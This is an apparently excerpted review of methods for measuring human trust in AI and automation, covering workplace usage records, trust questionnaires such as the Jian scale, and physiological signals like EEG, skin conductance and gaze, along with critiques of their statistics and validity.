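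The record would still need careful reading. A programmer may switch off approval requests because they trust the agent, because they are tired of clicking, or because they are working on a copy of the files and can undo any mistake. The last case involves little trust, because the programmer has little to lose. Someone who approves every action one by one may not be reading the requests. A useful record would therefore include what each action could have damaged, whether the user could reverse it, and whether they later did.

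### Why behaviour at work is ambiguous too

The German study shows how choices made for convenience can look like trust. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged as normal in the AI software, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI software at first could not enlarge all four images at once. Cases were also easier to discuss at consensus conferences when everyone had marked the images in the same software, and some colleagues did not use the AI. A researcher who had only the usage log might have concluded that these radiologists trusted the AI with easy cases but not with difficult ones.

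This behaviour was so common that Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis. They used statistical weighting to make the groups more comparable when they estimated how many cancers the AI helped to find. The 48% acceptance rate was not corrected in this way. It describes only radiologists who had chosen to use the AI for that examination, and they may have had a higher opinion of it than those who had not.

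Employers can also raise reliance directly. Penda's managers measured how often each clinician left a warning unresolved and told clinicians how they ranked. Some clinicians probably came to value the tool as they used it, while others may only have wanted a better rank. The measure depended on the written notes, so a clinician could sometimes clear a warning by changing the record without treating the patient differently.

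The wide variation in usage figures is therefore unsurprising. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* covers 50 studies. Only six reported how often clinicians used the system, which ranged from 45% to 89% of eligible cases, and only four reported how often clinicians overrode its alerts, which ranged from 12% to 38%. *Improving Medication Safety in Chronic Kidney Disease* reviews trials of software that helps doctors prescribe safely for kidney patients. Clinicians in those trials followed the advice between 17% and 74% of the time, and the obstacles included time pressure, lack of training and software that crashed. These ranges reflect differences between systems and workplaces more than how much doctors trust AI.

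### What laboratory experiments are still good for

The best argument for laboratory work is that it can isolate a cause. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians saw a language model's diagnosis in different formats. When the diagnosis was wrong, they followed it 25% to 31% of the time in the standard format. When the model instead listed several possible diagnoses, they followed its wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. It would be hard to isolate the effect of format using hospital records, because hospitals that use different formats also differ in their patients, staff and rules. Researchers also could not deliberately give doctors wrong advice about real patients.

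In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This suggests that some of what looks like excessive trust in AI is a general tendency to follow advice, which field data on AI alone could not show.

The direction of an effect might carry over to a hospital even if the percentages do not. Suppose doctors follow wrong advice 30% of the time with one format and 70% with another in the laboratory, but 10% and 20% of the time at work, where they know the patient and can ask a colleague. The laboratory results would greatly overestimate reliance but still show correctly which format is riskier.

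This works only if the missing context affects both formats in roughly the same way. A busy doctor might never read past the first line of a list, and the difference between the formats could then shrink or reverse. In the experiments on fat in meals, a preference reversed between two artificial tasks, so researchers should not assume that the direction of an effect will be the same in a hospital.

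To test whether laboratory experiments predict reliance at work, researchers could give a group of doctors two versions of a system in the laboratory, use the results to predict which one they will rely on more in their clinics, and then randomly assign the versions there. A silent version like Penda's would show what doctors do without advice, and long follow-up would show which advice was right. Researchers would need to repeat this for several features, since one correct prediction could be luck.

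One study has already used part of this design. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model, and could then revise the plan. Physicians at the clinics examined the same patients, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. The study thus followed the procedure of an advice-taking experiment, with real patients and an independent check on the answer. If the same health workers also revised plans for written cases, researchers could compare how far each person follows advice in an experiment and at work.

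## Questionnaires as a complement to behaviour

Clinic records show what clinicians did with an AI's advice but not what they thought of it. The simplest way to find out what they thought is to ask them in a questionnaire. In research on automation, people's answers match their behaviour only loosely, so a researcher cannot use one measure in place of the other.

### How well ratings match behaviour

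Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that measured both trust ratings and "dependence", their word for using automation or acting on its recommendations. The correlation across people was low, so those who said they trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In a separate group of experiments where researchers varied the automation's accuracy, greater accuracy raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

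Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, cites an earlier review that found an average correlation of 0.15 between trust and dependence. Differences in trust therefore accounted for only about 2% of the differences in dependence. Individual results ranged from −0.23 to 0.71.

Some of the data behind this average are weak, since the 25 correlations come from only ten papers and two of them, −0.16 and 0.71, come from groups of six people. But the average does not depend on these small groups, because weighting each correlation by its number of participants gives about 0.16. The true figure may be slightly lower, because one paper reported a significant correlation but gave no number for a non-significant one.

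The finding that ratings rose "twice as fast" also needs careful interpretation, because a rating from 1 to 7 and a percentage of recommendations followed have no common unit. The comparison depends on how a researcher converts one to the other. In addition, people who already follow most recommendations have little room to follow more.

Newer studies of AI have found somewhat higher correlations. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment in which trust explained 5.8% of the variation in how far dermatologists moved towards the AI's advice, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, found a correlation of 0.425 between trust and following the AI's advice.

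The fact-checking result is hard to interpret because the correlation was negative in each of the three groups in the sample, ranging from −0.17 to −0.35. The overall figure could still be positive if some groups both trusted the AI more and agreed with it more. But differences between the groups would then have to account for about half of all the variation, which seems a lot for a change in the AI's explanations. None of these figures deserves much weight. A later paper, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reports the same numbers but calls the ratings "subjective reliance" instead of trust.

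Love and colleagues cite one earlier study that found a strong relationship between ratings and behaviour, and others that found large differences between the two. One team named these differences the "trust reliance paradox".

### Why the correlation might be low

One explanation for a low correlation between ratings and behaviour is that they capture an attitude and an act, which need not agree even when both are measured perfectly. A more worrying possibility is that the ratings don't capture trust either, but a general liking for the system or a habit of giving high scores.

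Another explanation is that trust does affect behaviour, but so do other things. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, describe a model by Gao and Lee in which a person's preference for automation over doing the task by hand (P) is their trust (T) minus their self-confidence (SC):

P = T − SC

Suppose one operator rates their trust in the automation at 8 out of 10 and their self-confidence at 9, while another rates theirs at 4 and 2. The first would prefer to work by hand and the second would prefer to use the automation, although the first trusts it twice as much. In Patton's experiments, which included a simulated warehouse and a task of detecting hostile ships, people also used automation more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence.

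The model also shows how far self-confidence can lower the correlation between trust and preference, even when nothing else affects preference. If trust and self-confidence vary equally from person to person and have a correlation of ρ with each other, the correlation between trust and preference is √((1 − ρ)/2). This is 0.71 if trust and self-confidence are unrelated and 0.5 if ρ is 0.5, as it might be if some people give high ratings to everything.

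Task difficulty can push trust and behaviour in opposite directions. As *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains, people may depend on automation more when a task is hard for them. But the automation may also make more mistakes on hard tasks, which lowers their trust.

A third explanation is noise in the measures. The reliability of a measure is the share of its variation that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. Noise lowers a correlation according to this formula:

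observed r = true r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose the true correlation between trust and behaviour is 0.5, and the reliability is 0.8 for the questionnaire and 0.3 for the behavioural measure. The observed correlation will be 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.24. A reader might conclude that trust hardly matters, when unreliable measurement has roughly halved the correlation.

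The reliability of 0.3 for the behavioural measure is an assumption, but a low figure is plausible when a study records just a few choices by each person. Collecting four times as many choices would raise the reliability to 0.63, according to a standard formula, and the observed correlation would then rise to about 0.36.

Noise alone is unlikely to explain Patton's low average correlation. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and the behavioural measure 0.3, an observed correlation of 0.15 implies a true one of about 0.31. For the true correlation to be 0.5, the behavioural measure's reliability would have to be only about 0.11.

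Researchers can test these explanations against each other. If the correlation rises when they record more choices, noise was part of the problem. If trust predicts behaviour better once they account for self-confidence and task difficulty, other causes were hiding its effect. If neither helps, it becomes more likely that the questionnaire and the behaviour measure different things.

### Differences between people and changes within a person

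Trust ratings and behaviour can correlate weakly across people even when each person's behaviour changes with their own trust. Suppose Ana tends to give higher ratings than Ben. She rates an accurate system 6 and a poor one 4, while he rates them 4 and 2. Both follow 80% of the accurate system's recommendations and 60% of the poor one's. Ana follows no more advice than Ben despite her higher ratings, but each of them follows less advice from the system they rate lower.

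This may be why general questions about trust are poor predictors of reliance on AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that, in earlier studies, people's general tendency to trust did not predict how much they relied on AI. The paper instead proposes comparing the rating a person gives after one decision with whether they switch to the AI's answer in the next.

In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) tracked ratings and behaviour over time. They analysed data from 80 people who judged whether pictures contained more blue or more orange squares, saw an automated aid's recommendation and then gave a final answer. The aid's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% over six blocks for half the participants and fell from 100% to 50% for the rest. Participants rated their agreement with "I can trust the automated detection system"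 31 times.

Trust ratings stayed flat in both groups. But the share of disagreements in which participants switched to the aid's answer rose by about two percentage points per block in one group and fell by about three in the other. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was. Patton and Wickens found that ratings responded to accuracy more than behaviour did, whereas here only behaviour responded.

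Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked the feedback to judge their own performance. The colours were split 51 to 49, so it was also hard to see whether the aid was right. Participants' behaviour could still have varied with the aid's accuracy without their opinion of it changing. A perfectly accurate aid disagrees with people only when they are wrong, which is probably when they are less sure of their answers. People who switch whenever they feel unsure will therefore switch more often with an accurate aid, even if they have not noticed its accuracy.

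### The most common trust scale

Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the best-known questionnaire on trust in automation in 2000. People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". According to *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), it was the most common questionnaire in 128 highly cited articles, but only 17 used it. Another 35 used at least some questions of their own.

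The scale is older than modern AI, so researchers have tested whether it still works. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), 270 Americans each read a description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app that performed either well or badly. Trust scores were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher for the systems that performed well. A second study, with another 270 people, varied whether the system acted with integrity, and this also had a strong effect on scores.

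Twelve questions are too many to ask every few minutes, so the researchers also developed a short version with three statements:

- "I am confident in the AI assistant."
- "The AI assistant is reliable."
- "I can trust the AI assistant."

The short version distinguished between good and bad systems in two further studies. None of its three statements mentions integrity, but scores still fell when the assistant lacked it. The short version is therefore useful for detecting a change in trust, but not for telling whether people have come to doubt the assistant's ability or its motives.

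Both versions predicted people's intention to use the AI. In the first two studies, trust scores, the system's quality and personal characteristics together explained more than 70% of the variation in intentions. This is much higher than Patton's 2%, but people rated their trust and their intentions in the same survey, and "I can trust the AI assistant" is close in meaning to "I would follow the system's recommendation." The researchers also chose the three statements partly because they predicted intentions well. Nobody had to act on the AI's advice, and the researchers call for tests with actual behaviour.

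### Are trust and distrust opposites?

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because the two sets of ratings had an almost perfect negative correlation (about −0.95). Researchers therefore often reverse the distrust answers, so that 7 becomes 1, and average all 12 answers. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) calls this a problem because a 2008 test of the scale found two separate but related factors.

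People with very different attitudes can get similar combined scores. Someone who answers 4 to every statement scores 4. Someone who has never used the system, and so answers 1 to every statement, whether about trust or distrust, scores 3.5. Someone with strong reasons for both trust and distrust, who answers 7 to every statement, scores 4.5.

Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the scale on 1,485 people. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle, with one system working well and the other faulty. The faulty chatbot claimed, for example, that the sky is brown, and the faulty vehicle did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian.

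| Average score, from 1 to 7 | Good chatbot | Faulty chatbot | Good vehicle | Faulty vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 4.57 | 2.00 | 4.10 | 2.06 |
| Distrust | 2.31 | 4.81 | 2.90 | 4.95 |

Scharowski and colleagues then tested whether the answers fitted a model with one underlying attitude or two. The one-attitude model failed all three main criteria for good fit. The two-attitude model was clearly better but still failed one. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70, which is strong but far from −0.95. Some of that correlation comes from combining ratings of good and faulty systems. The published averages and spreads imply a correlation of only about −0.46 among people who watched the same video.

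The results on emotions gave some further support for treating trust and distrust as separate attitudes. Positive feelings correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust. If distrust were just the opposite of trust, the two correlations should have been about the same size.

A person can sensibly both trust and distrust a chatbot. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts one to write poems but always checks its scientific references. But this person may simply trust the chatbot more for some tasks than others, in which case asking about each task separately would be more useful than a distrust score.

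The two factors may also come from the wording, because every distrust statement is negative and people can misread or skip over negative statements. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this, as do the researchers who developed the short version. Researchers could test it by adding statements such as "I am not confident in the AI". If people answer these more like the distrust statements than the trust statements, wording is probably part of the explanation.

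Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against a combined score, while the other team also found two factors but considers the overall scale fit for use. Reporting a separate score for each factor seems better, since it takes no extra questions and readers can still combine the scores.

### Weaknesses of questionnaires

Many researchers change a questionnaire before using it. Vereschak and colleagues found 32 papers that used questionnaires with several questions, and 19 of these had altered the original. Some replaced words, for example changing "system" to "decision aid", and some removed questions. Eight did not report what they had changed. None of the papers tested whether the altered version still worked, although even small changes in wording can affect people's answers. The 32 papers also used 21 different questionnaires, which makes their results hard to compare.

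Middling answers are another problem, because a 4 out of 7 may mean moderate trust, mixed feelings, no opinion or a wish to finish quickly. Even the chatbot that made no mistakes got an average trust score of only 4.57. In an aviation study, *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT) on Aeronautical Weather-Hazard Decision*, average scores on a 12-item scale ranged only from 4.02 with the most basic version of a weather tool to 4.58 with the best. The difference was statistically significant, but it is hard to tell how half a point would affect people's use of the tool. The study is also missing ratings from 27 people who did not click the link to the questionnaire.

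People may also give answers that make them look good, which psychologists call social desirability bias. A doctor may not want to admit trusting a program over their own judgement, and an employee may hesitate to criticise software that a manager chose. Anonymity reduces this pressure but does not remove it, because people also like to think well of themselves.

Asking participants about trust after the task avoids interrupting them but relies on memory, and Wong and colleagues list recall bias among the limits of self-report. Asking during the task may change what the researcher is trying to measure. Someone who has just rated an AI as untrustworthy may check its next answer more carefully than they otherwise would.

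### What to ask, and when

Despite these weaknesses, ratings can help explain why people behaved as they did. In the maze with a cash bonus, for example, nearly half of the people who went back to a failed robot did not say they trusted it, which their choice alone could not have shown. In *Show me the evidence*, one participant who looked at the evidence wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A log of clicks would look the same for someone who was just interested.

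Researchers can also ask people how much they trust a system they have to use or have not used yet. Patton argues that trust matters even when it does not change how much people use automation. Operators who must depend on a system they distrust may feel more stress and spend more time watching it, which leaves less attention for their other work. These effects would not show up in how much they use the system.

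The best time to give a questionnaire depends on the research question. In the survey by Vereschak and colleagues, 22 of the 55 studies with questionnaires used them only after people had used the system, and five used them both before and after. A single rating at the end may be enough to compare two randomly assigned groups. To follow changes in trust, researchers could ask the full set of questions before and after the task, and the three short ones at natural breaks during it.

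The timing of a questionnaire also matters, because people who rate their trust just after following a system may infer that they trusted it from the fact that they followed it, as the volunteers who followed the robot in the staged fire may have done. Asking before a decision keeps that decision from influencing the rating, though earlier decisions may still do so. Researchers could also leave out the ratings for a randomly chosen group to test whether answering the questions changes how people behave.

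The questions should also match the behaviour. The one that accompanied the trust game with GPT-4o did not, because it asked about correct information. Even a well-matched rating can give different results in different tasks, as in the experiments on fat in meals, where people's preferred explanation reversed between tasks. One more question, about people's confidence in their own ability, would help show whether they accepted the AI's answer because they trusted it or because they doubted themselves.

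## Physiological signals as a complement to behaviour

Unlike questionnaires, sensors can record people continuously without interrupting their work. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* gives this as a reason for the growing interest in estimating trust from bodily signals. Such estimates are difficult because no known bodily response occurs only with trust.

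| Signal | What the sensor records | Proposed link with trust | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain activity | Voltages on the scalp | A strong response to an AI's error may show that the person expected it to be right | Surprise at any rare event, attention; blinks and muscle movement distort the recording |
| Skin conductance | How easily a small current passes through the skin, which rises with sweating | Arousal may show unease about relying on the AI | Uncertainty, stress, excitement, movement |
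| Heart rate and its variability | The beats, and how much the time between them varies | High variability may show that the person is at ease | Workload, stress, physical exertion |
| Gaze and pupil size | Where the eyes rest and for how long, how they move, how wide the pupils are | People may watch a system less when they trust it | Interest, difficulty of the task, workload, brightness of the screen |

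According to *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025), bodily signals often reflect stress or arousal, and no single one is perfectly reliable.

### Arousal in a game between students

An experiment with human partners shows that arousal can easily have a cause other than distrust. In *Trust and Uncertainty in Strategic Interaction*, Jagadale and Vemuri (2025) had 16 pairs of students play the centipede game, in which players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking the larger part of a growing sum. One student in each pair wore skin-conductance sensors on two fingers. In half the games, the students knew that play could last up to ten turns. In the other half, a computer could end the game at random, with a probability that rose each turn.

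When the game could end at random, students' skin conductance responses were on average 21% higher after they passed and 37% higher after their partner took the money than when it could not. Each student had the same partner in both kinds of game, and the computer added the uncertainty, so the extra arousal need not mean that students trusted their partners less.

Students who rated their partner as more trustworthy waited longer before taking the money, at least when they knew how long the game could last. Skin conductance did not correlate significantly with the trust ratings. This is weak evidence against a relationship, because the correlations reported for the random games were each based on only 6 to 11 people.

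### From arousal back to trust

Even if distrust usually causes arousal, a researcher who sees arousal cannot conclude that the person distrusts the AI. Suppose that 30% of the moments in an experiment are low-trust moments. Arousal appears in 70% of these and in 40% of all other moments. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an aroused person has low trust:

P(low trust | arousal) = (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.21 / 0.49 ≈ 0.43

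Of 1,000 moments, 300 would be low-trust, and arousal would appear in 210 of them. It would also appear in 280 of the other 700. Of the 490 moments with arousal, only 210 (43%) would be low-trust.

The signal still carries some information, since arousal raises the probability of low trust from 30% to 43% and its absence lowers the probability to 18%. But a researcher who diagnosed low trust whenever a participant was aroused, and only then, would be right 63% of the time, while one who ignored the sensor and never diagnosed low trust would be right 70% of the time.

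Adding a second signal with the same error rates would raise the probability to 57% if its errors were unrelated to those of the first. In practice the errors are likely to be related, because a hard task can make someone sweat and also raise their heart rate. The second signal would then partly repeat the errors of the first.

### Brain responses to a program's errors

Brain recordings can be tied more closely to what an AI does. An electroencephalogram (EEG) measures voltages through electrodes on the scalp. The response to a single event is small compared with the brain's other activity, so researchers average the recording over many similar events. This average, called an event-related potential, has positive and negative peaks at particular times after the event.

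*Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026) looked for a sign of trust in these peaks. The 24 participants worked at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. They began with the flanker task, in which five letters flash on a screen and the person presses one button if the middle letter is S and another if it is H. The letters on either side may match it, as in SSSSS, or conflict with it, as in HHSHH. Conflicting letters raised participants' average response time from 485 to 531 milliseconds and lowered their accuracy from 98% to 96%.

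When people press the wrong button in an experiment, their EEG typically shows a negative peak, the error-related negativity, about 50 milliseconds later. A positive peak, the error positivity, follows 200 to 300 milliseconds after the press. Both can also appear when someone watches another person make a mistake. In 2018, de Visser and co-authors found both peaks in people watching what they believed was a machine-learning program. The positive peak was larger when the program was usually right and in people who said they trusted it more.

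Stites and colleagues had participants watch a similar simulated program. A white letter appeared, followed by a yellow letter that was the program's answer. The program was right 60% of the time in two blocks of 160 trials and 90% of the time in two others. In one block at each accuracy level, the program was right more often for one letter than the other, and the researchers told half the participants about this beforehand. After each block, participants rated their trust in the program from 1 to 5.

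The program's errors produced no detectable error-related negativity. They did produce an error positivity, but it was about the same size whether the program was right 60% or 90% of the time. Only a later positive peak, 500 to 700 milliseconds after the answer, depended on the program's accuracy. It was larger for errors by the more accurate program, which participants also rated as more trustworthy. Telling participants about the program's weaker letter affected neither their brain responses nor their ratings.

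The late peak probably reflects surprise. Stites and colleagues compare it with a well-known response to many kinds of rare events, and errors were a quarter as common in the 90% blocks. Surprise is some evidence of trust, since people who expect a program to be right should be more surprised when it is wrong. But someone who had seen a loaded die land on six nine times out of ten would also be surprised by a two, without trusting the die to do anything for them.

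The late peak was also only weakly related to trust ratings. Of the 12 correlations tested, one for each of the three peaks in each of the four blocks, one was significant. In the 60% block where the program favoured one letter, people with a smaller late peak reported more trust (r = −0.49). In the 2018 study, a larger response was associated with more trust, though in a different peak.

Chance could explain the new correlation. If there were no real relationships, at least one of 12 independent tests would give a result this strong roughly one time in six. The published p-value of 0.032 seems to include a correction for only two tests, and correcting for all four blocks would raise it above the usual threshold of 0.05. With only 24 people, the study could also easily have missed a moderate correlation. The averages for errors in the 90% blocks are particularly uncertain, because each block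 contained only 16 errors and the researchers discarded about a fifth of all trials because of blinks, movement and other noise.

Participants also made no decisions with the program's help and were not vulnerable to its mistakes, as Stites and colleagues acknowledge. The results are more useful for studying what comes before trust. The error positivity could show which of an AI's mistakes people notice, and the late peak could show which ones they did not expect, both of which are hard to learn from a questionnaire.

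### Watching the eyes and the mouse

Eye trackers are cheaper and easier to wear than an EEG cap, and their data are easier to relate to trust. A driver who trusts an automated car has less reason to keep checking it. Stites and colleagues describe a study in which people spent more time watching an automated parking system that they reported trusting less. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, similarly cite a strong relationship between drivers' trust ratings and how often they monitored the automation.

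Heart signals have worked less well in a similar setting. Stites and colleagues also describe a study of a self-driving golf cart in which heart rate and its variability agreed little with ratings or behaviour. The researchers measured these signals over 20 seconds after each incident, a long window compared with a glance, and the signals may have reflected stress or workload.

*In the user's eyes we find trust* (Dechant, Lukashova-Sanz and Wahl, 2023), a proposal from researchers at the optics company Zeiss, describes a virtual-reality game in which a person and a robot arm remove spoiled sweets from a box. The researchers expected people with little trust in the arm to watch it longer and to look back and forth more often between its side of the box and their own. They also planned to record pupil size and blinking, which vary with mental workload. The paper has no results yet, and gaze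 is hard to interpret in this task because a person who keeps glancing at the arm may distrust it or may be trying to coordinate with it.

Recording mouse movements is cheaper still, because it needs no extra equipment. In *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics*, Dechant, Poeller and colleagues (2023) asked 146 people in the United Kingdom to judge whether tweets were offensive, with suggestions from a simulated AI. After each of 40 judgements, participants rated their trust in the AI and their confidence in their own decision.

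When people reported more trust, they decided sooner and moved the mouse faster and over a shorter distance, but these relationships were very weak. Trust, confidence, age and gender together explained only 8% of the variation in average speed, the most predictable feature, and 0.8% of the variation in maximum speed. Age and confidence were both more strongly related to average speed than trust was. A fast, direct movement towards a button is therefore very weak evidence of trust, and the person may just as well have already known the answer.

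### Reading health information with sensors attached

A more recent experiment combined gaze with several other signals. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people, nearly all aged 18 to 34, to read 12 answers to health questions, such as what a migraine is. Health professionals had written half of the answers and GPT-4 the other half. Each answer carried a label, sometimes false, attributing it to human professionals or to AI. After each answer, participants completed a 13-item questionnaire on how much they trusted the information.

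On a scale from 1 to 5, participants gave GPT-4's answers an average of 3.85 and the professionals' answers 3.62. The labels had the opposite effect, with averages of 3.80 for answers labelled as human and 3.67 for those labelled as AI. Both differences were statistically significant.

The physiological results were less clear. Heart-rate variability and skin temperature were both higher when people read answers labelled as AI. Skin temperature was also higher when GPT-4 had written the answer. Heart rate and skin conductance did not differ significantly, although the skin-conductance results covered only 34 people because some recordings were unusable.

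Sun and colleagues ran 18 tests on these signals and did not correct for multiple testing, arguing that most of the signals were uncorrelated. This is a poor reason, because each unrelated test adds a separate chance of a false positive. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 18 tests. The study found three, which is suggestive, but none would survive a strict correction.

The meaning of these differences is also unclear. High heart-rate variability usually indicates low arousal, which the researchers link with comfort and trust, yet it occurred with the AI label, which people trusted less. The researchers interpret warmer skin as a sign of more stress in the results section and of less stress in the discussion. A signal that can be interpreted either way cannot show whether someone trusts the information. None of the heart or skin signals correlated significantly with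 trust ratings.

Gaze did correlate with the ratings. People who trusted the information more tended to look longer at the label each time their eyes rested on it, with wider pupils. In the parking study, however, more looking was associated with less trust. The two results are compatible, because people watch a machine to catch its mistakes but may read a label out of interest. Researchers therefore need to establish what looking indicates in each task before using it to measure trust.

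People who trusted the health information less moved their eyes more over the on-screen questionnaire. This could show doubt about the information, as the researchers suggest, or just difficulty in choosing an answer.

### Programs that predict trust

Many researchers now train a machine-learning classifier to use these signals to sort moments into high and low trust. They label the training examples as high or low trust based on participants' ratings or behaviour.

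A classifier trained this way learns to predict the labels, including their errors. If some participants gave high ratings to please the researchers, the classifier will label signs of wanting to please as trust. If the researchers counted every accepted recommendation as trust, the classifier will learn to detect acceptance, including by people who accepted because they did not know the subject. Perfect accuracy would show only that the signals can substitute for the rating or the behaviour.

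Sun and colleagues suggest that physiological signals could help verify what people say about their trust. Their classifier cannot do this by itself, because they trained it on those same statements and counted a prediction as an error when it disagreed with a participant's rating. To show that a signal captures something the rating missed, researchers would have to show that it predicts a separate outcome, such as whether the person later checks the AI's answers, better than the rating does.

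The labels can also lose information. Sun and colleagues divided the ratings at the median, so two nearly identical ratings could receive opposite labels. Average ratings in every condition were above 3.5 out of 5, so many of the "low-trust" readings probably came from people who trusted the information moderately well.

Their best classifier was 73% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing. It used gaze alone, and adding the heart and skin signals did not make it more accurate. Those signals did help with the harder task of predicting the exact rating, where gaze alone explained 25% of the variation and all the signals together explained 35%. The 73% is probably slightly too high, because it was the best result from ten kinds of model, some of which did barely better than guessing.

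The researchers tested each model on a person whose data they had left out of training, which is a stricter test than many. This gives some reason to expect similar accuracy for new people like these participants, but much less for older people, another screen layout or a different task, such as supervising a robot. Even at 73% accuracy, many low-trust readings would be false alarms where low trust is rare. If the classifier were equally accurate for high and low trust, and 30% of moments were low-trust, about 54% of its low-trust readings would be correct.

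Physiological responses also differ between people. According to *PPTP* (2025), a study of people working with robots, earlier models were not robust because they relied on individual physiological responses without a standard measure of performance for reference. *PPTP* adds performance information to guide the prediction. This may well improve accuracy, but it makes the result harder to interpret, because a model with a record of the robot's latest failure could predict low trust without any physiological data. A fair test would compare the *PPTP* model with one that uses only the performance data.

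### What the signals add

Sensors are most useful for questions about timing because, as *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* points out, ratings can miss rapid changes in trust. A signal can show how someone responds within a second of an error and whether that response fades as errors become familiar. But if the only labels are ratings given every few minutes, researchers cannot check whether a predicted dip in trust between two ratings was real.

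In *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), classifiers using facial images or skin conductance predicted trust better with data from six to three seconds before a decision than with data from the last three seconds. The paper suggests that bodily signs of trust begin before people decide. The signals could also reflect how hard the decision was, or that people had already made up their minds.

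Physiological signals can also distinguish between people who act alike for different reasons. If two people accept the same recommendation, one after studying the evidence and the other without looking at it, an eye tracker would show the difference. It would rule out careful checking as the second person's reason for accepting, but it would not show whether that person trusted the AI or was just in a hurry.

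Physiological signals would have helped to decide between rival explanations in several experiments. In the staged fire, gaze could have shown which participants saw the exit sign, and skin conductance could have shown whether those who said they felt no danger were calm. In the Nairobi clinics, gaze could have distinguished clinicians who never looked at a warning from those who read it and disagreed. In the experiments on fat in meals, it could have shown whether people ignored the ingredient lists. These uses only require the signals to measure attention or arousal, which they do much better than they measure trust.

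*Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) combines brain activity, pupil size and behaviour. Walker and colleagues recommend that researchers consider collecting several kinds of measure, such as questionnaires with eye tracking. Agreement between measures is more convincing when they have different weaknesses. A rating and a classifier trained on that rating are not independent evidence.

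### Cost, intrusion and privacy

The equipment limits who takes part and what they can do. Sessions in the flanker experiment lasted up to three hours, and participants had to keep fairly still with 32 electrodes on their scalps. This is one reason samples are small and most of the tasks look little like ordinary work. Visible sensors may also change the attitude being measured, because they might intimidate people and make them trust the system less, as Dechant, Poeller and colleagues warn.

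Cameras avoid some of these problems. Software can estimate gaze from a webcam and heart rate from video of a face, so researchers could study people at home or at work without attaching sensors. But cameras can also record people who do not realise what software can infer from the video. An employee can decline to answer a question about the company's AI tool but cannot easily stop their pupils from widening. Sun and colleagues recommend asking for consent continuously and processing the data on the person's own device.

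They also propose systems that respond to the signals as people read. If a reader seemed overloaded or sceptical, for example, the system might make the AI label less prominent, particularly when the information was accurate. With current error rates, the system would often misjudge the reader's state. It could also discourage justified doubts, because a reader's pupils and heartbeat don't show whether the health advice is correct.
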